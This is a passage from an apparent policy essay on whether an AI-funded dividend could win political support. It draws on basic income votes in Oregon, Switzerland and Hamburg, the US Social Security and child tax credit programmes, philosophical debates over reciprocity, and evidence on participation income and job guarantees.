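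The effect of these arguments on the vote is hard to measure. A majority already opposed the measure in the poll that put support at 29%, and voters heard about prices, schools and drafting at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects. However, Jefferson Public Radio's *Progressive groups withdraw endorsements of Oregon Measure 118* (2024) reports that at least four progressive groups withdrew their endorsements.

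The supporters may also have chosen a weak argument. The Bend Bulletin's *Measure 118* (2024) quotes one of their text messages, which promised "yearly rebates of $1,600 for you (and your kids)" and described the measure as a tax cut. The message did not say that Oregonians had a right to a share of what companies earned in their state. Voters who judge a measure by what they would gain from it have little reason to keep supporting it once someone tells them that their groceries will cost more.

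### Distrust of the drafting and of government

The Swiss survey does not show how common distrust was, because it had no separate category for it. Distrust may have motivated some of the 43% of No voters whose first answer was too general or unusual to classify, and some of those who mentioned funding. The campaigners had published a detailed funding plan, but it evidently failed to convince people. Voters also had good reason to wonder what they would get, because the initiative left the amount to parliament, where almost everyone opposed the idea. The government's Bundesamt für Sozialversicherungen also wrote in a question-and-answer sheet that how the state would collect the money from people's earnings "remains open".

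Opponents in Oregon explicitly appealed to distrust of legislators, warning that they would have a "blank check" because a simple majority could redirect the money. Alaska's dividend has shrunk, which makes this concern hard to dismiss.

Other critics supported the measure's aim but objected to how it was drafted. The Oregon Center for Public Policy (2024), a progressive think tank, called it "poorly designed". According to Willamette Week's *A Think Tank That Advocates for Basic Income for Low Income Oregonians* (2024), the think tank supports a basic income for poor Oregonians but feared that the rebate would count as income and make them lose federal benefits. The measure included compensation for such losses, but the think tank argued that it would arrive too late and might itself count as income, reducing people's benefits again. Antonio Gisbert, who led the campaign for the measure,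 dismissed the concern.

In 2023, Hamburg's constitutional court stopped the campaigners' first attempt to reach the ballot, at the request of the governing Social Democrats and Greens. Its ruling, in the Hamburgisches Justizverwaltungsblatt (2023), held that the wording of a citizens' bill must protect people's freedom to decide whether to support it. The campaigners revised the bill and tried again.

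Distrust of government does not always help the No side. The Swiss public services initiative won a majority only among people who strongly distrusted the government, which had recommended a no vote. People who think politicians waste money might even prefer that it go straight to residents, provided they believe the payments will arrive.

### Turnout, money and the habit of voting no

More than half of eligible voters in both Switzerland and Hamburg did not vote, and the results don't show what they wanted. Low turnout can also defeat a proposal that wins a majority of votes. In Berlin in 2023, 51.1% voted for stricter climate targets, but the proposal failed because fewer than a quarter of all eligible voters voted for it, according to Mehr Demokratie (2025), an association that campaigns for direct democracy.

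Many people also vote no when they are unsure, because that leaves things as they are. All three Swiss initiatives failed on the day of the basic income vote. But this habit can't fully explain the defeat of Hamburg's trial. On the same day and at the same turnout, 53.2% of Hamburg's voters approved stricter climate targets. Most voters also said yes to each of the five other citizens' initiatives that have reached a vote there since 2004, according to the Statistisches Amt für Hamburg und Schleswig-Holstein. However, an alliance that included environmental groups campaigned for the climate targets, while a single association stood behind the trial, so the difference between the two results may reflect the strength of the campaigns as well as opinions of basic income.

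Opponents of Oregon's measure could afford far more advertising than its supporters, and no one knows how it would have done if both sides had had equal funds. Carpenter Media Group's *Measure 118 brought Oregonians together* notes that the measure lost in all 36 counties, so advertising would have had to change a great many votes to cause the defeat. Spending is a less likely explanation for the Swiss result, because opinion barely changed during the campaign.

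The Yes votes are also hard to interpret. Thirty percent of Swiss Yes voters gave as their first reason that they liked the basic idea or wanted to start a discussion, and the campaigners had said openly that they did not expect to win. Some of the 23.1% who voted Yes might have voted differently if the payment had had a real chance of becoming law.

Once people were receiving a dividend, a preference for leaving things as they are would increase support for keeping it, as it may have done in Alaska's 1999 vote on the fund's earnings.

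## US Social Security and the 2021 child tax credit

In 2021, most American families with children received monthly child tax credit payments, whether or not the parents had a job. The payments stopped after six months, so any public preference for keeping existing policies was not enough to save them. Social Security, the US public pension, goes mainly to people who have worked and paid a special tax, and it has lasted since 1935. The contrast seems to confirm that voters protect benefits they think recipients have earned, but the two programmes also differed in age, cost and the number of organised people ready to defend them.

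### Roosevelt's payroll tax

Employees pay 6.2% of their wages into Social Security, up to a yearly ceiling, and their employers pay the same amount, according to the Social Security Administration's *Fast Facts & Figures About Social Security, 2025* (2025). The Economic Policy Institute's *Social Security FAQ* reports that these contributions supplied 91% of the programme's funding in 2024. Most people must work and contribute for about ten years to qualify for a pension, though spouses and survivors can claim on someone else's record.

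In 1941 Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, suggested to President Franklin Roosevelt that the payroll tax had been a mistake. Roosevelt conceded the economic argument but said the contributions gave people a "legal, moral, and political right" to their benefits, and that because of them "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". According to Gulick's note of the conversation, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum*, Roosevelt also thought contributing destroyed the "relief attitude". This is one listener's record from six years after the law passed, so it is better evidence of how Roosevelt defended the tax than of why he chose it.

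The legal right to benefits turned out to be weak. Ephram Nestor had paid into Social Security for 19 years when the government deported him in 1956 for having once belonged to the Communist Party. It then stopped his pension. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) the US Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that contributors have no property right to future benefits. Congress can change the rules at any time. In 1983 it voted to raise the age for a full pension from 65 to 67 in stages, which is a benefit cut for everyone affected.

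The tie to contributions can even force a cut in benefits, because the programme may spend only its own money. The Congressional Budget Office projects in *Social Security's Finances* (2026) that the fund for retired workers and survivors will run out in 2032, after which current law would reduce their benefits. A benefit paid from general taxation faces no such automatic reduction. AI could worsen the shortage. If labour's share of income fell towards zero, as in the model of Growiec and colleagues, a payroll tax would raise less and less, and people who never found a job would have no contributions on which to base a claim. A dividend built like Social Security would therefore provide less support as more people came to need it.

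### What retirees get back

The pension depends on a person's earnings history, not on the tax paid. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* explains that the formula replaces a larger share of low earnings than of high ones. For people who turned 62 in 2025, the monthly pension at full retirement age is 90% of the first $1,226 of average monthly earnings, 32% of earnings from $1,226 to $7,391, and 15% of anything above that. Someone who averaged $2,000 a month gets about $1,351, and someone who averaged $8,000 gets about $3,168. If both worked for the same number of years, the second paid four times as much tax and gets 2.3 times the pension.

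Most people also get back more than they and their employers paid in Social Security taxes, even after counting interest. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Social Security Retirees Receive Far More Than They Paid In* cites official estimates that people retiring this decade are scheduled to receive benefits worth 133% of those taxes on average. The figure is 266% for the poorest fifth, 147% for the middle fifth, and roughly 100% for the richest fifth. These estimates assume the government pays scheduled benefits in full, but the committee expects a 22% cut when the trust fund runs out.

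The first pensioners did far better. Ida May Fuller, one of the earliest, paid in about $500 in today's money and collected about half a million dollars, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Congress has also continued to weaken the link between contributions and benefits. PJ Media's *CBO Says Social Security Insolvency Arrives in 2032 with Bigger Benefit Cuts* (2026), an opinion article, complains that the Social Security Fairness Act, passed at the end of 2024, gave some $200 billion to public-sector workers whose jobs had been exempt from the tax. Many of them had paid in through other jobs, or had a spouse who did.

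Social Security, which Americans think of as earned, gives a good deal of money to people who did not pay for it, and few voters object. Either they care less about whether benefits match contributions than about whether someone paid in at all, or they do not know how the programme works.

### Polls on cutting the pension

Many Americans do not know how Social Security is funded. In the Cato Institute's survey of 2,000 Americans in October 2025, 60% called it a retirement savings programme they had paid for and 24% called it welfare. About half did not realise that today's payroll taxes fund today's pensions. In a poll by YouGov (2026), 34% thought most recipients pay in more than they receive, and 18% thought the reverse.

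YouGov found that 67% wanted Social Security benefits raised and 2% wanted them lowered. In the Cato survey, 77% opposed cuts for current and future retirees, and 67% opposed paying only those in financial need. Yet 59% would accept cutting benefits that exceed what workers and their employers paid in. Taken literally, that would cut the average pension and hurt the poorest retirees most. People who accept such cuts presumably think they would apply to someone else.

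Support for the pension is weaker when people are told what it would cost them. In the Cato survey, 63% would raise payroll taxes "as much as necessary", but 77% would not pay $1,300 more a year themselves. However, Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) surveyed nearly 20,000 people in competitive states and districts and reported that majorities of both parties favoured tax rises and spending reductions that would together close the funding gap.

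Support for cutting benefits for current and future retirees also varied by age, from 47% among Americans under 30 to 6% among those aged 65 and over. Reciprocity and self-interest both predict this gap, since older people have paid in for longer and are also the ones collecting benefits.

### Six months of payments to parents

Before 2021, parents could subtract up to $2,000 per child from their income tax. If they owed less than that, the government refunded part of the difference, up to 15 cents for each dollar they earned above $2,500. A mother of two who earned $10,000 got $1,125, while a mother with no earnings got nothing. Good Authority's *Most Americans support Biden's expanded child tax credit* (2021) notes that the families of one-third of American children earned too little for the full credit.

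For one year, Congress raised the credit to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for older children, and dropped the earnings rule. Both of these mothers could now get $7,200 if their children were under six. Families could take half the money in monthly payments of up to $300 a child, and about 35 million families received the first payment that July (Leonhardt, 2021, *Manchin may pose a threat to getting child tax credits extended*). The amount began to shrink for married couples with incomes above $150,000, so the credit was nearly universal among parents.

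Child poverty fell to 5.2% in 2021 and rose to 12.4% the next year, according to *Why This Matters* (Shams, 2023). Pandemic stimulus cheques ended at about the same time as the expanded credit, so the end of the expansion does not account for the whole rise. But the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Recovery Package Should Permanently Include Families With Low Incomes* had predicted that the changes to the credit would cut child poverty by more than 40%. It attributed most of that reduction to paying the full credit to families with low or no earnings, rather than to the larger amounts.

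It was also the part that Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, most wanted to reverse. Democrats needed his vote in a Senate split 50–50. In September 2021 he complained about the lack of work or education requirements and said that "the people should make some effort". Deseret News' *Why Sen. Joe Manchin wants to change the rules* (2021) reports that a month later he asked that at least one parent work and that the credit stop at a household income of around $60,000. According to Truthout's *Democrats Lost 12-Point Lead Among Child Tax Credit Recipients After It Expired*, he also suggested privately, without evidence, that parents were spending the money on drugs.

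In December, Manchin opposed the whole bill that would have extended the credit. Business Insider's *Joe Manchin digs in on cutting the poorest parents out* (2022) reported that he was still insisting on a work requirement in January. By then the credit had gone back to $2,000, paid once a year, with the earnings rule restored.

Manchin had the power to end the child credit payments and said that recipients should work for them, and the payments then ended. Nothing comparable happened in Alaska's budget fights. But reciprocity cannot explain the proposed $60,000 income limit, which would have excluded a great many working parents. Manchin also wanted a much cheaper bill, and the child credit was among its most expensive parts, so he might have rejected the bill even with a work requirement.

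### Was he speaking for the voters?

Polls mostly supported his position on permanence. Morning Consult's *Who Gets Credit for the Expanded Child Tax Credits?* (2021) found that 50% of voters supported the payments, but only 35% wanted them to be permanent and 52% did not. In a survey by American Compass (2021), a think tank that wanted to keep the credit tied to work, 36% wanted the expansion to be permanent and another 20% supported it for that year only.

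American Compass asked the 20% why. Their main reasons were that a permanent credit could make people more dependent on government (39%) and that the country could not afford it (37%). Each group made up less than a tenth of all voters. American Compass did not ask the 26% who opposed the credit from the start for their reasons, and more of them may have resented parents who did not work.

American Compass emphasised that only 28% of voters wanted a credit that was both permanent and open to families with no one working. That figure seems to include people who were unsure, since 69% of 36% is 25%. When the survey asked about each change separately, supporters of permanently including families without a worker outnumbered opponents by six points. The margin was 23 points for a larger credit and 38 for monthly payments. Voters' doubts about the lack of a work requirement were mild, much weaker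 than the hostility American Compass described.

Campaigners on the other side, the Economic Security Project (2022), published a very different result from an October 2021 poll, in which 64% supported a permanent expansion after the question described it as "a tax cut for most families with children". Bailey (2021), in *How to Talk About the Child Tax Credit*, had found in May that this description worked best. It suggests that recipients work, because only people who pay tax can get a tax cut. That was misleading about the parents at the centre of the argument, who owed no income tax.

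### What Congress did next

In January 2024 the House of Representatives passed a smaller expansion that would have given low earners more but still required some earnings. Senate Republicans blocked it that August. The tax law of July 2025 permanently raised the credit to $2,200 and indexed it to inflation from 2026. Prices had risen by more than a quarter since the $2,000 credit began in 2018, so $2,200 bought less than $2,000 had then.

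Congress kept the earnings rule, but it applies only to the refund, so among people who do not work, it mainly excludes the poor. A couple who live on share dividends and owe income tax on them can claim the full credit without working, while a couple with neither earnings nor a tax bill get nothing.

The same law treated older people more gently. According to the Economic Policy Institute, it gave some higher-income pensioners a temporary tax break, which will also reduce Social Security's revenue. The law also included an unconditional gift, a $1,000 investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, whether or not the parents work. Children normally cannot withdraw the money before they turn 18, so no adult can live on it in the meantime.

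### Pensioners and parents

Several differences besides contributions could explain why the pension lasted and the expanded credit did not.

| At the end of 2021 | Social Security | Expanded child credit |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the programme | 86 years | Less than one year |
| If Congress did nothing | It continued | It ended |
| Main source of money | Its own payroll tax | The general budget |
| Organised defenders | AARP and other large pensioners' groups | No parents' group of similar size |

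The most important difference was probably that Social Security continued if Congress did nothing, while the expanded credit expired. Abolishing Social Security would have taken majorities in both chambers and a president's signature. Manchin's opposition alone was enough to end the expanded credit, but it would not have been if Congress had made the expansion permanent in March 2021. The deadline does not explain why Congress chose to keep the earnings rule when it wrote a permanent credit in 2025. Congress may have kept the rule because paying poor families in full is expensive, or because of concerns about reciprocity.

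In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argues that Social Security turned retirees into a political group that defends it. Older Americans were once less politically active than younger adults. As pensions grew, retirees gained money, free time and a shared interest in one programme, and organisations such as AARP began to mobilise them. Poorer pensioners, who depend most on the payments, became especially active in defending the programme, although poor people usually take less part in politics. On this account, any large and lasting payment could build a constituency, whether or not recipients had paid for it.

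Shams recalls that the credit's supporters hoped for something similar, with parents' support making it politically untenable to let the payments lapse. But the payments lasted only six months, which left very little time for that support to build. Parents are also harder to organise than pensioners, because they are busy and their children grow up. Truthout reports that Democrats lost a 12-point lead among recipients after the payments stopped, although the party was losing support generally at the time. Brookings' *The loss of the 2021 expanded Child Tax Credit deepened economic pessimism* (2026) finds that families who lost more money remained gloomier about the economy through 2024. Even so, recipients did not force Congress to bring the payments back.

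Longer-running state tax credits for low-paid workers give the theory only partial support. Rendleman and Yoder studied these credits, which states introduced at different times. Governors who introduced one gained votes and approval, but only in the first years. Recipients apparently rewarded the politician who started the payment and then got used to receiving it. The same pattern would help a government introduce a dividend more than it would help later governments keep it.

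Social Security also draws support because its recipients are old. In the survey that Good Authority describes, 81% supported programmes for older people and 63% supported programmes for families with children. Campbell, in a passage reposted in Hot Air's *Why isn't Biden's expanded child tax credit more popular?* (2022), treats Social Security and Medicare, the health insurance for older people, as rare exceptions to Americans' support for work requirements. Both programmes are contributory, but hardly anyone would expect an 80-year-old to look for work even if they were not. Comparing Social Security's recipients with parents therefore cannot separate sympathy for people who have paid in from sympathy for old people.

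### Universal and targeted programmes

Another explanation for Social Security's strength is that nearly everyone expects to receive it. In *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998), the Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued that a programme only for the poor separates them from the middle class, who pay for it and get nothing, while a programme for everyone gives the middle class a reason to keep it generous. The poor can therefore do better with a smaller share of a larger budget. For example, 30% of $400 million is $120 million, while 80% of $100 million is only $80 million. Korpi and Palme compared rich countries and found the largest reductions in inequality in those that targeted benefits least.

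This is less encouraging for an equal AI dividend than it sounds, because such a dividend is a flat payment. The most successful countries in Korpi and Palme's comparison, such as Sweden, combined a basic benefit for all with benefits that rose with earnings, so well-paid people also had benefits to lose. Korpi and Palme thought flat payments would do worse, because the better-off would buy private insurance and stop caring about the public scheme.

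Later tests of the original claim disagree. Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist reported in 2013 that, with newer data and more countries, the link between targeting and redistribution had become very weak and, if anything, had reversed. In 2018 Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël defended the claim, using a measure based on how programmes are designed instead of who receives the money. All of these studies compared countries' budgets and inequality, not voters' opinions of recipients.

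Stigma bears more directly on resentment. Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026), in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, found that Americans attached considerably less stigma to Social Security than to any of six means-tested programmes, but Social Security differs from those programmes in contributions and age as well as universality. Their conjoint experiment with 4,000 people tested the effect of broader eligibility separately. Respondents saw pairs of invented programmes and chose the more stigmatised one. Raising the income limit for a family of three from $10,000 to $58,000 made a programme four to five percentage points less likely to be chosen. Respondents were also about two points more likely to say they would be ashamed to receive unrestricted cash than help in kind. On these results, a broad cash payment would carry less stigma because of its breadth, though being cash would offset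 a little of that. But even the broader programmes in the experiment excluded the well-off, so it did not test a payment to everyone.

A programme can evidently be popular without universal coverage or contributions. Good Authority reports that in the 2021 surveys, 57% favoured the child credit, which went to most families, while 66% favoured food stamps, which go only to poor ones. The comparison is rough because food stamps were decades older and can only buy food.

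### One benefit, two descriptions

Three studies varied the description or terms of a single benefit, though none simply told half the respondents that recipients had earned it.

In *Do Means of Program Delivery and Distributional Consequences Affect Policy Support?*, Ashok and Huber (2020) described two new programmes to more than 3,000 Americans, one for the nutrition of newborns and their mothers and one for job training. They randomly described the benefit as either a tax reduction or a cash payment. Respondents supported the tax version substantially more. In the nutrition programme, they also thought that recipients of the tax reduction put in more effort than recipients of the cash. This fits the success of "tax cut" as a slogan for the child credit. But respondents also believed that the tax version would cost the government less, so beliefs about effort may explain only part of the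 difference in support.

In the Cato survey, 61% favoured reducing high earners' pensions to protect low earners. Support was 41% in another version of the question, which mentioned that high earners had paid more in, but that version also let people answer "unsure", and 30% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 59% still favoured the reduction. The reminder about contributions may have made people hesitate, but it hardly changed the balance between the two sides, so the lower support is weaker evidence of reciprocity than it looks.

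Sadoff and Samek (2019), in *The effect of recipient contribution requirements on support for social programs*, offered almost 5,000 Americans the chance to donate part of an $8 survey fee to a charity that gave poor families $10 baskets of fruit and vegetables. People gave 43% of the fee on average when families paid nothing for the basket. They gave five percentage points more when families paid $1, but about the same as the original 43% when families paid $5. Asking families to spend 25 minutes registering raised donations by about seven points.

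Reciprocity would explain why donors liked families to contribute, but not why they lost interest when the contribution grew. Sadoff and Samek think donors wanted a sign that families would eat the vegetables, but did not want the price to exclude the poorest. When families could choose any food, which removed doubt about whether they wanted it, their contributions made no clear difference to donations, although this part of the experiment was small. Sadoff and Samek also gave donors an unexpected option to use their gift to refund the family's payment, and 78% took it. This is weaker evidence against reciprocity than they suggest, because a donor might care whether people are willing to contribute and, once satisfied that they are, be glad to return the money.

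A payroll tax could not be this kind of sign, because employers deduct it whether or not a worker wants a pension. A small task that people chose to do before receiving a dividend, such as registering each year, would be closer to what the donors rewarded. It might win some support and take most recipients little effort, but some of the people who needed the money most would probably fail to register.

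## Participation income and guaranteed jobs

A yearly registration would show that people want a dividend, but it would not satisfy voters who think recipients should work for it. Two policies are meant to address that objection. A participation income pays everyone who does some socially useful activity, and under a job guarantee the government promises paid work to anyone who wants it. Both are based on the premise that the objection has some merit, and philosophers have disagreed about that since the 1980s.

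### The exploitation objection

Elster (1986), in *Comment on van der Veen and Van Parijs*, objects to basic income because "it is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labor of others". White (1997), in *Liberal Equality, Exploitation, and the Case for an Unconditional Basic Income*, bases the objection on a principle of reciprocity, which holds that people who willingly enjoy a decent share of what their society produces owe a reasonable amount of work in return, or less if a disability limits what they can do. White argues that those who take the share without doing the work exploit the people who do it. The best-known example comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu "must find a way to support themselves". If White is right, voters who resent an idle recipient have noticed a real injustice, and better information about the programme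 should not change their minds.

In an essay in an anthology De Wispelaere co-edited, Van Parijs replied with a story about two equally talented people, Crazy and Lazy. Crazy wants a high income and works hard for it, while Lazy would rather have free time. Widerquist (2006), in *Who Exploits Who?*, adds numbers to the story by imagining an island with four plots of land, where one unit of work on one plot produces one unit of food, just enough to live on.

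| | Crazy works | Crazy eats | Lazy works | Lazy eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone on the island | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Two plots each, no trade | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two plots each, with trade | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Without trade, Lazy leaves a plot unused and Crazy cannot farm as much as she would like. If she farms his two plots as well and gives him one unit of food, both are better off. Lazy now lives without working, but he lives on the rent from his fair share of the land. Van Parijs wants a basic income to do the same for a whole society, with people who use more than an equal share of the resources that nobody alive created paying those who use less.

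The philosopher Gijs van Donselaar compares the last row of the table with the first. Crazy would have four units of food if Lazy did not exist, so his presence leaves her with one unit less, while he gains from hers. Van Donselaar therefore considers Lazy a parasite, especially as he charges for a second plot he never wanted to farm.

Widerquist answers that Crazy loses out because the island is small. If another Crazy took Lazy's place, the first would have only two plots to farm, which she would like even less. He also thinks Lazy is a poor model of people who need a basic income, since Lazy has a spare plot and they usually own no land. Homeless people in New York want somewhere to sleep, but the law stops them from building even a shanty. Widerquist counts giving up access to land, so that others can own it, as a passive contribution to society.

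### Land, machines and jobs

A fair share of inherited wealth might not be worth much. Van Parijs estimated in 1991 that gifts and bequests came to 10–15% of national income in rich countries, and a tax could collect only part of that, because people would save less. He later conceded that a basic income funded only by natural resources and inherited wealth could range from "the pathetically low to the frankly negligible".

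Van Parijs therefore added jobs to the pool of resources to be shared. Firms often pay more than they need to fill a post, because well-paid staff work harder and replacing them is expensive. Equally skilled people without jobs would gladly do the work for less. Van Parijs calls the surplus an employment rent and argues that people with good jobs take more than their share of a scarce resource. Since nobody can measure the rent on each job, he would tax wages as a rough substitute. If he is right, even a dividend funded partly by taxing wages would not exploit workers, provided the tax took no more than the rent.

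White accepts part of this. Natural resources existed before anyone cooperated, so he thinks people can claim an equal share of their value with little or no duty to work. He extends this to some machines. If five people on an island build machines and die, and five newcomers find the machines, a newcomer who takes an equal share lives off nobody's present work. But jobs exist only because people cooperate, so White thinks anyone who wants a share of employment rents should contribute.

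The debate has since moved somewhat in Van Parijs's favour. White's *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income* concludes that three replies to the objection, including one about inherited assets, are powerful together, though there might still be other reasons of justice for conditions. Segall's *Unconditional welfare benefits and the principle of reciprocity* (2005) argues that what people owe each other in return depends on which initial distribution was just, which would mean that Lazy owes Crazy nothing for the food if the land was Lazy's.

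Lister (2020), in *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, points out that if accepting a benefit created the duty to work, people could avoid the duty by declining the benefit. He thinks the reciprocity objection works only if reciprocity limits what others owe a person who will not contribute. On this version, someone who surfs instead of working does nothing wrong, but the rest of society need not share with him.

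### If nobody's labour is needed

Elster's objection is weakest when machines do all the work, because there is then nobody else's labour to live off. The amount of work that White could reasonably expect would also fall towards zero. But his concession covers machines left behind by people who have died, and today's AI was built by living engineers and investors. They could still object that an unconditional dividend takes their property, and requiring recipients to volunteer at a library would not answer that objection.

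Van Parijs's argument about jobs is strongest while jobs are scarce, but it weakens as they disappear. Suppose 50 of 100 people have jobs that pay $40,000 and would do them for $25,000. The $15,000 difference is the rent on each job, which comes to $7,500 for each of the 100 people. If only ten such jobs remain, the rent comes to $1,500 per person. More competition for the last jobs might raise the rent on each one, but total rent cannot exceed total wages, and wages fall towards zero as a share of income in the model of Growiec and colleagues.

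He would then have to rely on nature and inherited technology. These could be worth far more than in 1991 if machines earned nearly all income, but someone would have to separate what past generations left from what living owners added. BIEN's *Philippe van Parijs, "Basic Income And Social Democracy"* quotes him as writing that the "bulk of our real income" is a gift from nature and the past. He is explaining what causes income, but people receive the gift as part of their wages and profits, mixed with the returns to their own effort and risk, so a tax on the gift usually falls on those returns too.

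The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticised Van Parijs's theory and expected taxpayers to resent supporting idle people. She observed, however, that Americans do not resent unearned income when it comes with ownership, as in Alaska, and suggested that a government could pay a basic income from public property revenue, such as mining royalties and broadcasting licence fees. Publicly held shares in AI companies would fit her suggestion. She also warned that such payments would give the public a reason to allow more damage to what it owns. Similarly, people who relied on dividends from AI companies might oppose safety rules that reduced the companies' profits.

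### Atkinson's participation income

Atkinson did not claim that an unconditional payment was unjust. He thought it would struggle to win political support, and offered a condition as a compromise. In the 1996 essay that De Wispelaere and his co-editors reprint, he lists the people who would qualify:

- employees and self-employed people
- people who cannot work because of illness, injury or disability
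- unemployed people who are available for work
- people over the minimum retirement age
- people in approved education or training
- people who care for children or for elderly or disabled dependants
- people who do approved voluntary work

The list leaves out a healthy adult below retirement age who does none of these things, such as Rawls's surfer or someone who retires at 45 on an inheritance. Atkinson also expected some people to miss out because of problems that an unconditional payment would avoid.

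His costings suggest that the condition would exclude few people. In a computer model of British taxes and benefits, the government could have paid each qualifying adult about £18.25 a week in 1992, mostly by abolishing income tax allowances. If everyone else had changed their behaviour to qualify, the payment would have fallen to £17.75. The ratio of the two payments implies that about 97% of adults already qualified, so the condition would have excluded roughly 3% and given everyone else an extra 50p a week.

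These sums were too small to live on, and Atkinson wanted better social insurance alongside them. Raising the basic rate of income tax from 25% to 35%, and the higher rate to 50%, would have increased the payment to between £37 and £39.

Some advocates think the participation condition has merits beyond being a compromise. Pérez-Muñoz, in *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities*, expects it to direct people towards unmet social needs better than the voluntary choices of basic income recipients would. The Social Policy Association's *Participation Income Outperforms Basic Income as a Future Social Security Model* argues that in an automated economy a basic income could lose its legitimacy because it gives recipients no chance to reciprocate. But people who receive a basic income can still volunteer, although the scheme gives them no way to prove to others that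 they have done so.

### Checking who takes part

To provide that proof, officials must know how people spend their time. De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007), in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, think this makes the policy unworkable. They consider three ways to write the rule. A short rule could require ten hours a week of paid work, university study, volunteering for a charity or care for close relatives. It would be easy to understand, but it would exclude a woman who looks after an elderly neighbour, and people could exploit it by setting up sham charities. A broad rule could pay anyone engaged in a "socially valued activity", but each caseworker would then have to decide which activities society values. A detailed table of approved activities would settle more cases in advance, but it would be too long and complex for claimants or caseworkers to know fully,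 so in practice it would also give caseworkers more power to decide.

Employers have payroll records and universities have lists of students, but nobody keeps records of who cares for a parent at home. The state can send inspectors or take people's word for it. De Wispelaere and Stirton conclude that a government must give up one of three things:

- If it accepts many activities and checks them strictly, it gives up cheap and unobtrusive administration.
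- If it accepts only activities that are easy to check, it gives up recognition for many carers and volunteers, and the scheme resembles ordinary benefits with work requirements.
- If it accepts many activities and hardly checks them, it gives up any real condition, and the scheme becomes a basic income in all but name.

De Wispelaere and Stirton think supporters of participation income agree only while its details are vague, and expect them to split once a government has to decide how strictly to check participation. The philosopher Brian Barry guessed that checking would be so costly and intrusive that governments would abandon the scheme or make it unconditional. De Wispelaere and Stirton reply that a scandal about cheating could just as easily lead a government to tighten the rules.

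Atkinson's figures support their case on cost. An extra 50p a week is £26 a year, so if checks cost more than £26 per recipient, honest participants would have been better off without the condition, assuming that dropping it would not have led more people to stop working. If so few people are idle, strict checks are hard to justify as a way to save money, and their main benefit would be public approval.

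Laruffa, McGann and Murphy (2021) would avoid strict monitoring and penalties by letting citizens help design activities they find meaningful. This might make taking part more pleasant, but it comes close to accepting many activities with little checking. In Sadoff and Samek's experiment, donors gave more when poor families did a small task, which suggests that a light condition can still win some goodwill. But voters, unlike those donors, would hear about people who cheated.

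The political theorist Robert Goodin thought a participation income could at worst be as oppressive as "the most tyrannical labor exchange", and at best pay people for good things they were doing anyway. The outcome would depend on who decided what counted as participation. American experience gives some reason to fear the worst case. De Wispelaere and Stirton report that officials in Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main US cash welfare programme, impose most penalties for missed appointments and badly completed forms. These penalties fall on disorganised people, who may not be idle.

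### Guaranteed jobs

A job guarantee avoids some of these problems because the state knows who turns up for work. It offers publicly funded jobs, usually socially useful local ones, to people who cannot find other work. The idea has a long history. Franklin Roosevelt's Works Progress Administration employed Americans during the Depression, and India's rural employment scheme has provided work for between 5 and 100 million people a year since 2006.

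Participation in the guarantee is voluntary, unlike in "workfare" programmes, which cut the benefits of people who refuse to work or train. People therefore have fewer obligations than under a work requirement. The guarantee also addresses one unfairness of such requirements, that the state demands work from people whom nobody will hire. It applies regardless of why someone is poor. In Boston Review, Van Parijs traces this attitude to the scholar Juan Luis Vives, who argued in 1526 that no healthy poor person should remain idle, but that the public should still feed people who had gambled their money away.

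Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans surveyed favoured a federal job guarantee funded by a higher tax on incomes above $200,000. Support rose to 75% in a version of the question where the tax applied only to incomes above $1 million. The choice experiments on basic income found a similar preference for taxing the rich.

### What unemployed Austrians want

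Lehner (2026), in *What Do Unemployed Workers Want*, compared guaranteed jobs and basic income directly. He surveyed 1,215 unemployed people in Austria by telephone in mid-2021, in five languages. Each respondent heard about both policies, in random order, with a monthly after-tax payment randomly set at €1,000, €1,500 or €2,000. The lowest amount was about the average unemployment benefit, the middle one was a low wage, and about a third of Austrian workers earned less than the highest.

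The guaranteed job involved non-profit work in the respondent's area and was open to anyone unemployed for more than a year. The basic income went to everyone and required nothing in return, but it replaced existing social benefits.

| Monthly payment | Support guaranteed jobs | Support basic income | Would take a guaranteed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 73% | 53% | 34% |
| €1,500 | 88% | 63% | 69% |
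| €2,000 | 91% | 71% | 84% |

On average, 84% supported guaranteed jobs and 62% supported basic income. Most supporters of one also supported the other. At €2,000, 70% favoured both, and no more than 6% favoured basic income while opposing guaranteed jobs at any level. Lehner concludes that the two policies complement each other. Respondents who opposed both tended to be healthier, to receive higher unemployment benefits and to have had more prestigious jobs.

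The 22-point gap may not be due to the work condition alone, because the policies differed in other ways. The basic income abolished existing benefits, while the guaranteed job left them in place. With a basic income of €1,000, someone on the average unemployment benefit would have gained little or no money and lost any other help. If this were the main reason for the gap, we might expect the gap to shrink as the payment rose, but it was 20 points at both €1,000 and €2,000. That counts somewhat against the explanation, although higher pay also made the jobs more attractive.

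Support for guaranteed jobs also doesn't imply support for compulsory work, because respondents were approving an extra option that anyone could refuse. At €1,000, 35% supported the scheme but said they would not take a job in it themselves. Willingness to take a job jumped at €1,500, which suggests that people wanted proper pay, not just something to do. A government that required work for a dividend no larger than existing benefits would probably meet much more resistance.

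Lehner surveyed the people who would use these policies because their acceptance affects whether the policies work. Unemployed people usually favour such programmes more than the general public does, so his figures are probably an upper limit on support among voters as a whole. His respondents also expected to receive help, whereas the exploitation objection comes from people who pay for that help.

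### The trial in Gramatneusiedl

The Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl has tried a job guarantee. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief by Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, summarises the results. The programme offered a job, after a short preparation, to residents who had been unemployed for at least nine months, and nearly all of them accepted.

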